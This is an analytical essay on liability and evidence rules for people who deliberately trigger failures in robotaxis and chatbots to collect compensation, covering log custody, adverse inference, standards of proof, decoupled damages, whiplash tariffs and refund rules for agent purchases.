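An independent custodian could remove most of the operator's control over the log. When a robotaxi detected a collision, it would encrypt the recording and automatically send a copy to the custodian before any employee could change it. The custodian would release it to both sides if someone made a claim. The Florida Highway Patrol unintentionally played a similar role when it kept the Tesla's computer for five years.

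A triggerer could no longer accuse the operator of doctoring the log or hope the operator had lost it, and an honest victim would no longer depend on the operator to search for it. The operator would still choose what the car records and what counts as a collision, so a regulator would need to set both.

The recordings also show passengers and passers-by, and a central store of them would attract hackers and police requests. Keeping only a few minutes around each collision limits that risk, but a shorter recording is less likely to show tailing. For chatbots, where people may mention an illness or a debt, the custodian could hold only a digital fingerprint of each conversation, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested for medical images. But a fingerprint couldn't restore a transcript the operator had deleted.

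### Access for both sides

In Germany, people who need to pursue or resist a claim after a crash already have a right to data on whether a person or the automated system was driving. The car's owner must arrange for them to receive it. Extending that right to full sensor logs would help people who can't afford a forensic expert. The hacker in the Tesla case said the company had since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the same data from a crash today.

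But a triggerer could use the log to learn how the car reacts, or change his story to match the video. To reduce the first risk, a court can release what the sensors detected and withhold the planner's internal calculations unless the dispute depends on them. To reduce the second, the operator can take the claimant's statement before releasing the recording. Tran probably wouldn't have mentioned standing traffic if he had watched the dashcam video first. Honest people also misremember crashes, so a wrong speed or distance shouldn't count as a lie.

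A claimant may need other users' records to show that a failure also happens to people who aren't trying to cause it. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, the publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT conversations partly to rebut the charge that they had "hacked" the chatbot. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that a magistrate judge rejected this proposal and the district judge upheld her ruling in full.

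*OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the magistrate judge considered the users' privacy adequately protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order would restrict who could read the conversations. Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats, but *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers soon asked for deleted ones too. None of the users had sued anyone. In a dispute over a single refund, a court could ask a neutral expert to search for the suspicious wording and report only how often it occurs.

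### When the log is missing

Having to pay the other side's costs, as Tesla did, may not discourage an operator from losing evidence. Suppose an honest claim is worth 500,000, and the claimant has a 95% chance of winning with the log but only 40% without it. Losing the log then saves the operator 275,000 on average, or 225,000 if the court makes it pay 50,000 in costs.

When a party loses data it should have kept, a court can prevent it from benefiting by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the data would have hurt that party. In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume this about lost electronic data only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. Intent is as hard to prove against an operator as against someone accused of deliberately triggering a failure. A rule that also covered careless losses would protect honest victims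 better, and it is reasonable to expect a robotaxi company to back up the recording of a crash.

But triggerers could exploit an automatic rule. If an operator deletes its recordings after 90 days and people have three years to sue, a triggerer can wait until day 91 to make a claim. The inference should therefore apply only to data that the operator had a duty to keep or that the claimant asked for in time. For a collision, the duty should last as long as the right to sue, because some injuries take months to appear. For ordinary driving, a short period is enough, and it limits how long the operator keeps recordings of people who merely passed the car.

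### Who must prove intent

If claimants had to prove that they didn't cause a failure on purpose, many honest ones would lose. A cyclist without a camera may have only her word. The operator has the recording and can compare it with other claims, so it is better placed to prove intent than she is to disprove it.

The standard of proof matters as well. The two independent flags in the earlier example, which made triggering 77% likely, would meet the usual civil standard, but 23 of every 100 people refused on that evidence would be honest. If 1% of claims are triggered, reaching 90% certainty takes evidence about 900 times as likely to come from a triggerer as from an honest claimant, compared with 324 times for the two flags. American courts have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", that would suit an accusation this serious.

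Under that standard, a driver who triggers one crash, tells a plausible story and never tries again will often get his money. Repeat offenders and rings would benefit much less from it, because each further crash, false statement or text message adds to the evidence against them. The operator could also request the claimant's own dashcam video and event data recorder, and a court could draw an adverse inference if he destroyed them.

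A custodian and a court-appointed expert would cost more than a disputed $40 refund. A shop can instead email the customer a transcript when each chat ends, which gives both sides the same record at almost no cost.

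## Liability rules that change the payoff

Better evidence makes operators more likely to catch triggerers, while liability rules determine how much a triggerer collects if he isn't caught. Requiring operators to pay in full for every failure gives them a strong reason to build safe systems and compensates the people they harm. But it also offers the largest reward to someone who causes a failure on purpose. Reducing the size or frequency of payments leaves honest victims with less compensation too, unless the rule distinguishes them from triggerers.

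### Four ways to decide who pays

Under a negligence rule, the claimant must show that the operator was careless, for example because it released software it should have known was faulty. Under strict liability, the operator pays for any harm its system caused, however careful it was. Many countries combine strict liability with a defence that reduces the payment by the claimant's own share of the blame. Under no-fault compensation, an insurer or a fund pays whoever was hurt, regardless of blame, usually up to a limit and often only for medical bills and lost earnings.

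An invented example compares the payoffs under each rule. A failure causes a loss of 100. A triggerer spends 30 on an attempt and has a 20% chance of exposure, which carries a penalty of 50. Courts find the operator careless in half of all cases, the fault defence cuts compensation by 30% for anyone who was visibly careless, and the no-fault scheme pays at most 60. The earlier formula gives the triggerer's expected gain.

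| Rule | Triggerer receives if undetected | Triggerer receives if detected | Triggerer's expected gain | Honest victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 100 if the operator looks careless, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 on average |
| Strict liability with no exceptions | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Strict liability with a fault defence | 70 | 0 | 16 | 100, or 70 if visibly careless |
| No-fault compensation | 60 | 0 | 8 | 60 |

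Strict liability with no exceptions would pay a triggerer even after the operator had shown that he caused the failure deliberately. In practice, fraud law prevents this, which lowers his expected gain to 40. The fault defence still compensates a careful victim in full, which is why it looks best in the table. A triggerer who drives as lawfully as Acero's simulated attacker would also have an expected gain of 40 under this defence, because he shows no carelessness either.

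The figures for negligence and no-fault are probably too low. A triggerer can pick failures that make the operator look careless, so he should win more than half the time. Under a no-fault scheme, he can collect after any crash, even if the AI made no error. If that cuts the cost of an attempt to 10, his expected gain rises to 28. New York has no-fault motor insurance that covers up to $50,000 of basic losses per injured person, and it still has many staged crashes.

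Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts can't evaluate, an advantage the table leaves out. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that courts can't judge many of the decisions that make a car safe, such as whether its sensors should detect black ice. A manufacturer liable only for negligence can neglect whatever the courts overlook, while a strictly liable one pays for the resulting crashes and so has a reason to prevent them. Likewise, an operator that keeps paying for a weakness only triggerers have found will want to patch it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, adds that rules which ignore fault leave companies less room to argue their way out of liability.

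A fault defence lets operators contest a claim by pointing to the claimant's own conduct. A cyclist who crashed into a delivery robot in Austin in 2024 sued its operator, Avride, alleging that the robot had failed to give way. Avride blamed the cyclist's negligence, according to Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive*. Nothing suggests that he crashed on purpose.

Jurors may also blame victims for a machine's mistakes. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans stories about unintended harm from generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Some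 of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

Under comparative fault, each percentage point of fault assigned to the victim reduces the compensation by 1%. A few American states still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim ends the claim. Participants rarely changed their findings when Nguyen and colleagues told them about such all-or-nothing rules, so an honest victim can't count on a sympathetic jury to get around the rule. A safer defence against triggering would require the operator to prove that the claimant acted deliberately, while ordinary carelessness would still reduce compensation by the usual percentage.

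### Models of careless drivers

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models how liability affects the way people drive near self-driving cars. A lawmaker first decides how much care to expect from people and from cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors will be. Finally, human drivers, who can tell which cars drive themselves, decide how careful to be around them. The manufacturer and the drivers each try to minimise their own spending on care plus their share of crash losses, while the lawmaker tries to minimise the total for everyone.

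The law divides the loss from a crash by comparative negligence. If r is the standard of care for people divided by the standard for cars, then

driver's share = (r ÷ driver's care) / (r ÷ driver's care + 1 ÷ car's care).

Suppose the car takes three times as much care as the driver. With equal standards (r = 1), the driver bears 75% of the loss. If the lawmaker halves the standard for people, the driver's share falls to 60%.

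In the simulations, people drove less carefully near self-driving cars than near each other. As these cars became more common, the manufacturer made them safer and people took even less care, until the cars made up about 70% of traffic. Crashes still became rarer overall. The best value of r fell as the cars spread and dropped below 1 once they made up more than half of traffic, which means the law should be stricter with self-driving cars than with human drivers beyond that point. Di and colleagues chose many of the numbers to guarantee that the model had a single solution, so the threshold of one half is not a forecast.

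The drivers in this model are careless but honest, and they lose money in every crash. Someone who triggers a crash deliberately but passes for a careless driver would benefit from the recommended rule. In the example, halving r raises the manufacturer's share from 25% to 40%, so the manufacturer pays 60% more for the same crash. A lawmaker who wants to be lenient with careless drivers therefore needs a separate rule for those who trigger crashes deliberately.

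*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which people choose between self-driving and ordinary cars. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the law splits the cost of the damage between the manufacturer and the car's owner. Raising the manufacturer's share leads it to build safer cars, but it also raises their price, so more people buy ordinary cars, which crash more often in the simulations. The best share to assign the manufacturer is 100% if safety is expensive to improve, but zero if it is cheap, because the manufacturer then provides plenty of it anyway.

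The earlier *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) uses a model calibrated to the American car market to follow self-driving cars over time. In the model, strict liability made the cars safer in the long run but reduced early spending on safety and slowed their spread. A negligence rule encouraged early spending on safety without reducing safety later.

The zero share in the 2024 model doesn't apply to most robotaxis, because when one company builds, owns and runs the cars, there is no private owner to pay the rest. Neither model includes anyone who profits from a crash. Including them would probably weaken the case for full liability somewhat, since payments to them would raise the price of every car or ride.

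### Paying the claimant less than the operator pays

The award that attracts triggerers doesn't have to equal the payment that keeps operators careful. In *Decoupling Liability*, Polinsky and Che (1991) propose setting the two separately, with the government keeping any surplus or covering any shortfall. Several American states were already doing something similar with punitive damages. Iowa let some plaintiffs keep only 25%, and Florida 40%.

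Polinsky and Che wanted to reduce the cost of litigation and mentioned fraud only in a footnote. In their model, an injurer takes more care when an accident is likely to cost it more, which depends on how many victims sue and how much each suit costs. A lawmaker can therefore cut the award to victims, so that fewer sue, and raise what the injurer pays per suit until it takes as much care as before.

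Suppose victims' legal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each suit costs the operator 10 to defend. The award a victim receives and the payment the operator makes are both 60. Victims sue if the award exceeds their legal costs, so 60% sue, and an accident costs the operator an average of 0.6 × 70 = 42. If the award falls to 40 and the payment rises to 95, only 40% sue, and an accident still costs the operator 0.4 × 105 = 42. The two sides' combined legal costs fall from an average of 24 to 12 per accident, but average compensation, counting victims who don't sue, falls from 36 to 16.

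The same separation can make triggering unprofitable. Suppose the operator pays 100, the chance of exposure is 0.2, the penalty is 50 and an attempt costs 30. If the claimant receives all 100, a triggerer expects

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 30 = 40.

If the claimant receives 50, the triggerer expects

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 − 30 = 0.

The operator still pays 100, so it has the same reason to prevent the failure as long as people keep claiming. But an honest victim who lost 100 now loses half of it. The operator could instead leave the full award in place and raise the chance of exposure to about 47%, which would also bring the triggerer's expected gain to zero. Decoupling therefore makes most sense where investigation is very expensive or can't establish intent.

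Some real victims would also stop claiming. A person who must spend 60 to claim gains 40 from an award of 100 but would lose 10 from an award of 50. The lawmaker can keep the operator careful by raising what it pays, but this person would still lose money by claiming. Polinsky and Che suggest paying claimants only a fraction of the defendant's payment when losses are small and a multiple of it when they are large. Paying a multiple would be dangerous here, and they themselves warn that an award larger than the defendant's payment invites people to invent harms.

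Higher payments also make defendants fight harder. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2002) cites a study in which lawyers worked more than two and a half times as many hours on the typical case worth over $500,000 as on smaller ones. Raising the payment can therefore make each remaining suit so expensive that decoupling no longer saves money. Choi and Sanchirico find that claimants should receive at least as much as defendants pay when the stakes are high, the defendant is rich and juries often make mistakes. A serious injury claim against a large AI company could easily meet those conditions.

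Private settlements are the biggest practical problem. If a court would make the operator pay 100 but give the claimant only 50 of it, both do better by settling for 75 out of court, and the triggerer then expects 20 instead of nothing. A settlement could even restore the whole reward for triggering. In Polinsky and Che's model, the claimant makes a final demand and gets everything the defendant would have paid at trial, plus the legal costs the defendant saves by settling. A court could review each settlement and collect the government's share, but most small claims never reach a court.

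Shavell proposes the extreme form of decoupling, strict liability under which all the damages go to the state. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000. The payments cancel out, so each bears only half of the $50,000 total. If both pay the state instead, each bears $50,000 and has a reason to consider the whole loss when choosing a car and deciding how far to travel. Shavell designed the rule for roads on which every car drives itself, and expects victims to rely on their own insurance.

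A triggerer would get nothing from the operator under this rule, but he could still claim on his own policy, as the Jeep driver in San Jose did after brake-checking a truck. The rule also gives both sides a reason to hide the crash, since in the example they would save $50,000 between them. A pedestrian who had provoked a collision could ask the operator for money to keep quiet. Shavell relies on electronic records and compulsory reporting to prevent this, but Cruise filed false reports, so the records have to reach the state without passing through the operator.

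### Whiplash, dishonesty and staged crashes

England and Wales have tried a cruder way to lower the payoff. Since 31 May 2021, a fixed tariff has set the compensation for pain from most whiplash injuries in cars. At the original rates, a claimant received £240 for an injury lasting up to three months, compared with a pre-reform average that the government put at about £1,750. For an injury lasting nine to twelve months, the tariff was £1,320, compared with about £3,100. The reform also banned settlements without medical evidence and stopped most claimants with injuries worth up to £5,000 from recovering their lawyers' fees.

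Four passengers who faked a short injury could once expect about £7,000 between them, and under the original tariff they would get £960. But the tariff did much less to discourage exaggeration. Claiming that a short injury lasted nearly a year used to add £1,350 to the payout and now adds £1,080. Claimants can also add injuries outside the tariff, such as a bruised knee. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that they can recover ordinary damages for these, with a deduction for any overlap.

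Motor injury claims fell from about 650,000 in the year before the pandemic to under 400,000 a year after the reform. We can't attribute the whole drop to less fraud, or even to the tariff, because traffic also changed and many honest people may have decided that £240 wasn't worth the effort. The tariff cuts compensation for an honest person with ten weeks of neck pain as much as for a fraudster. The reform also introduced a claims website meant to be used without a lawyer, but about nine in ten claimants still used a representative, and in 2023 a parliamentary committee criticised long delays.

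Another English rule increases what a dishonest claimant can lose. Under section 57 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, a court must dismiss an entire injury claim if the claimant has been "fundamentally dishonest", unless this would cause substantial injustice. In 2018 the High Court applied the rule to a volunteer at the London Paralympics who had broken his wrist. Because he had invented about £14,000 of gardening costs, the court also dismissed the genuine part of his claim, worth nearly £27,000.

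The volunteer risked £27,000 to gain £14,000, so such a lie stops paying once the chance of exposure reaches about 34%. If a court had struck out only the false part, he would have risked almost nothing by lying. The rule does little to deter a triggerer whose whole claim is false, because he has no genuine compensation to forfeit. It is more useful against rings, because it also covers dishonesty about another person's claim from the same accident. A driver with a real injury can lose all his compensation by vouching for a passenger who was never in the car. Nobody seems to have measured how many false claims the rule has prevented. Insurers can count the cases in which courts apply it, but not the false claims people decide not to make.

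In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed motor insurance reforms that included measures against staged crashes. New York had already made staging a crash a felony in 2019. Hochul proposed making it easier to prosecute the people who organise crashes as well as the drivers, and giving insurers more time to investigate suspicious claims. She also wanted to tighten the definition of "serious injury" that lets a victim sue for pain and suffering, and to limit damages for drivers who were mostly at fault or were breaking the law, for example by driving uninsured.

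The first two measures are well targeted, because an organiser who pays recruits to make claims escapes most of the penalty, and a short deadline for payment lowers the chance of exposure. The limits on damages are much less well targeted. A staged crash is meant to put the blame on somebody else, so a rule against drivers who were mostly at fault will seldom affect a successful fraudster, but it will reduce payments to careless people with real injuries. Trial lawyers objected that the package would take rights away from victims, and consumer groups doubted that insurers would pass on the savings.

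### Who pays when a car drives itself

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, including anyone inside, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or anyone was careless. The insurer can reduce the payment for the claimant's own fault, as it could after a crash with a human driver. This is close to the third rule in the table.

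The Act applies even if the car only partly caused the accident. A taxi driver who accelerates into a robotaxi as it changes lanes could argue that the lane change was a partial cause, even though the robotaxi drove well. If a court put 75% of the blame on him, he would still collect a quarter of his loss, whereas a negligence rule would give him nothing. The insurer would have to prove fraud to avoid paying. Courts have had little chance to test this, because the full system for authorising self-driving cars isn't due until 2027.

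The United States has no national rule on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Axios expects liability to move to the manufacturer or software provider once nobody in the car has to supervise. The legal scholar William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman have proposed holding a "computer driver" to the same standard as a careful human and making the manufacturer liable for its mistakes. A victim would then have to prove how the car drove, which can be done with video, instead of finding the flaw in its software. An operator would win if a careful person couldn't have avoided the crash either, which protects it against the most blatant staged crashes.

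In 2019, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed something closer to no-fault. Manufacturers of highly automated cars would pay for every injury arising from the cars' use once such cars make up a quarter of all registered vehicles. This would make claims easy for honest victims, but also for anyone willing to accept a minor injury for the money. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* reports that some states demand more insurance from automated fleets than from ordinary motorists. California requires $5 million. Large policies protect people with severe injuries, but they also made trucks attractive to the New Orleans ring.

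Under article 76 of China's road safety law, the car's side owes nothing if a pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car on purpose. In other collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, the car's side generally pays for losses beyond compulsory insurance. It pays less if the victim was at fault, and up to 10% even if it did nothing wrong itself. When two motor vehicles collide, liability for those losses depends on fault. A rule in Shenzhen makes the owner or manager of a driverless car pay first, but they can recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

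In 2026 Chinese authorities proposed a new road safety law with specific rules and responsibilities for automated vehicles and their manufacturers. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* links the proposal to the breakdown that stranded passengers in Wuhan. The exception for deliberate collisions would be worth keeping and widening. As written, it doesn't clearly cover a pedestrian who makes a robotaxi swerve into something else, or an accomplice riding in the back seat.

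### How much of a chatbot's mistake to honour

A shop that honours every offer its chatbot makes is in a similar position to an operator under strict liability with no exceptions. It could limit its losses by honouring mistakes only up to a cap. With a cap of $50, a customer offered a $76,000 car for a dollar would get $50 off. Most honest customers would lose little, because most mistakes are small. But the bereaved Air Canada passenger would have lost most of his C$650.

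A cap also does little to stop someone from repeating the trick. If each new account costs $2 to open and the trick always works, someone with 1,000 accounts makes $48,000. To prevent this, the shop would need to honour at most one mistake per payment card and bring in an employee once the day's total passed some limit. Both rules are easy to build into a checkout.

The shop could instead compensate only customers who relied on the mistake, and only for what that cost them. Lawyers distinguish this from giving customers the bargain they expected. Suppose a chatbot offers a $400 jacket for $40, and a customer pays $40 and spends $15 travelling to collect it. Honouring the offer would give him the jacket for $55 in all, while compensating his reliance would only return the $55. An honest customer would be disappointed but no poorer. A triggerer would gain nothing unless he exaggerated his expenses,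 and he would need receipts to do that.

The Air Canada passenger would have done well under this rule, because the wrong answer cost him the whole fare reduction. If the chatbot had given him the real policy, he could have applied for the reduced fare before he travelled. Someone who copied his story to deceive the airline would also need to qualify for the fare, and even then would get no more than they could have had by applying on time.

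A reliance rule may cost the shop too little. A shop could profit from a chatbot that attracts customers with false discounts, since most people would discover the error before spending anything. To deter this, a regulator could fine shops whose chatbots often misquote prices and keep the fines itself, as decoupling would suggest. A reliance rule also suits small purchases poorly, because proving reliance would cost more than the mistake is worth. A sensible compromise would be to honour the first small mistake without questions and require proof of reliance for anything larger.

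Mistakes by personal agents resemble payment fraud, and Britain has a useful precedent. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a bank transfer. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half.

A similar rule could require an agent's operator to refund a purchase that planted text had caused, minus a small deduction. If the deduction were $50, a user who regretted buying a $60 gadget would get back only $10 by falsely blaming planted text. Someone whose agent had emptied a $1,000 account would still get back $950. Making the seller's payment company bear half the cost of the refund would give the company a reason to freeze the money before the fraudster could withdraw it.
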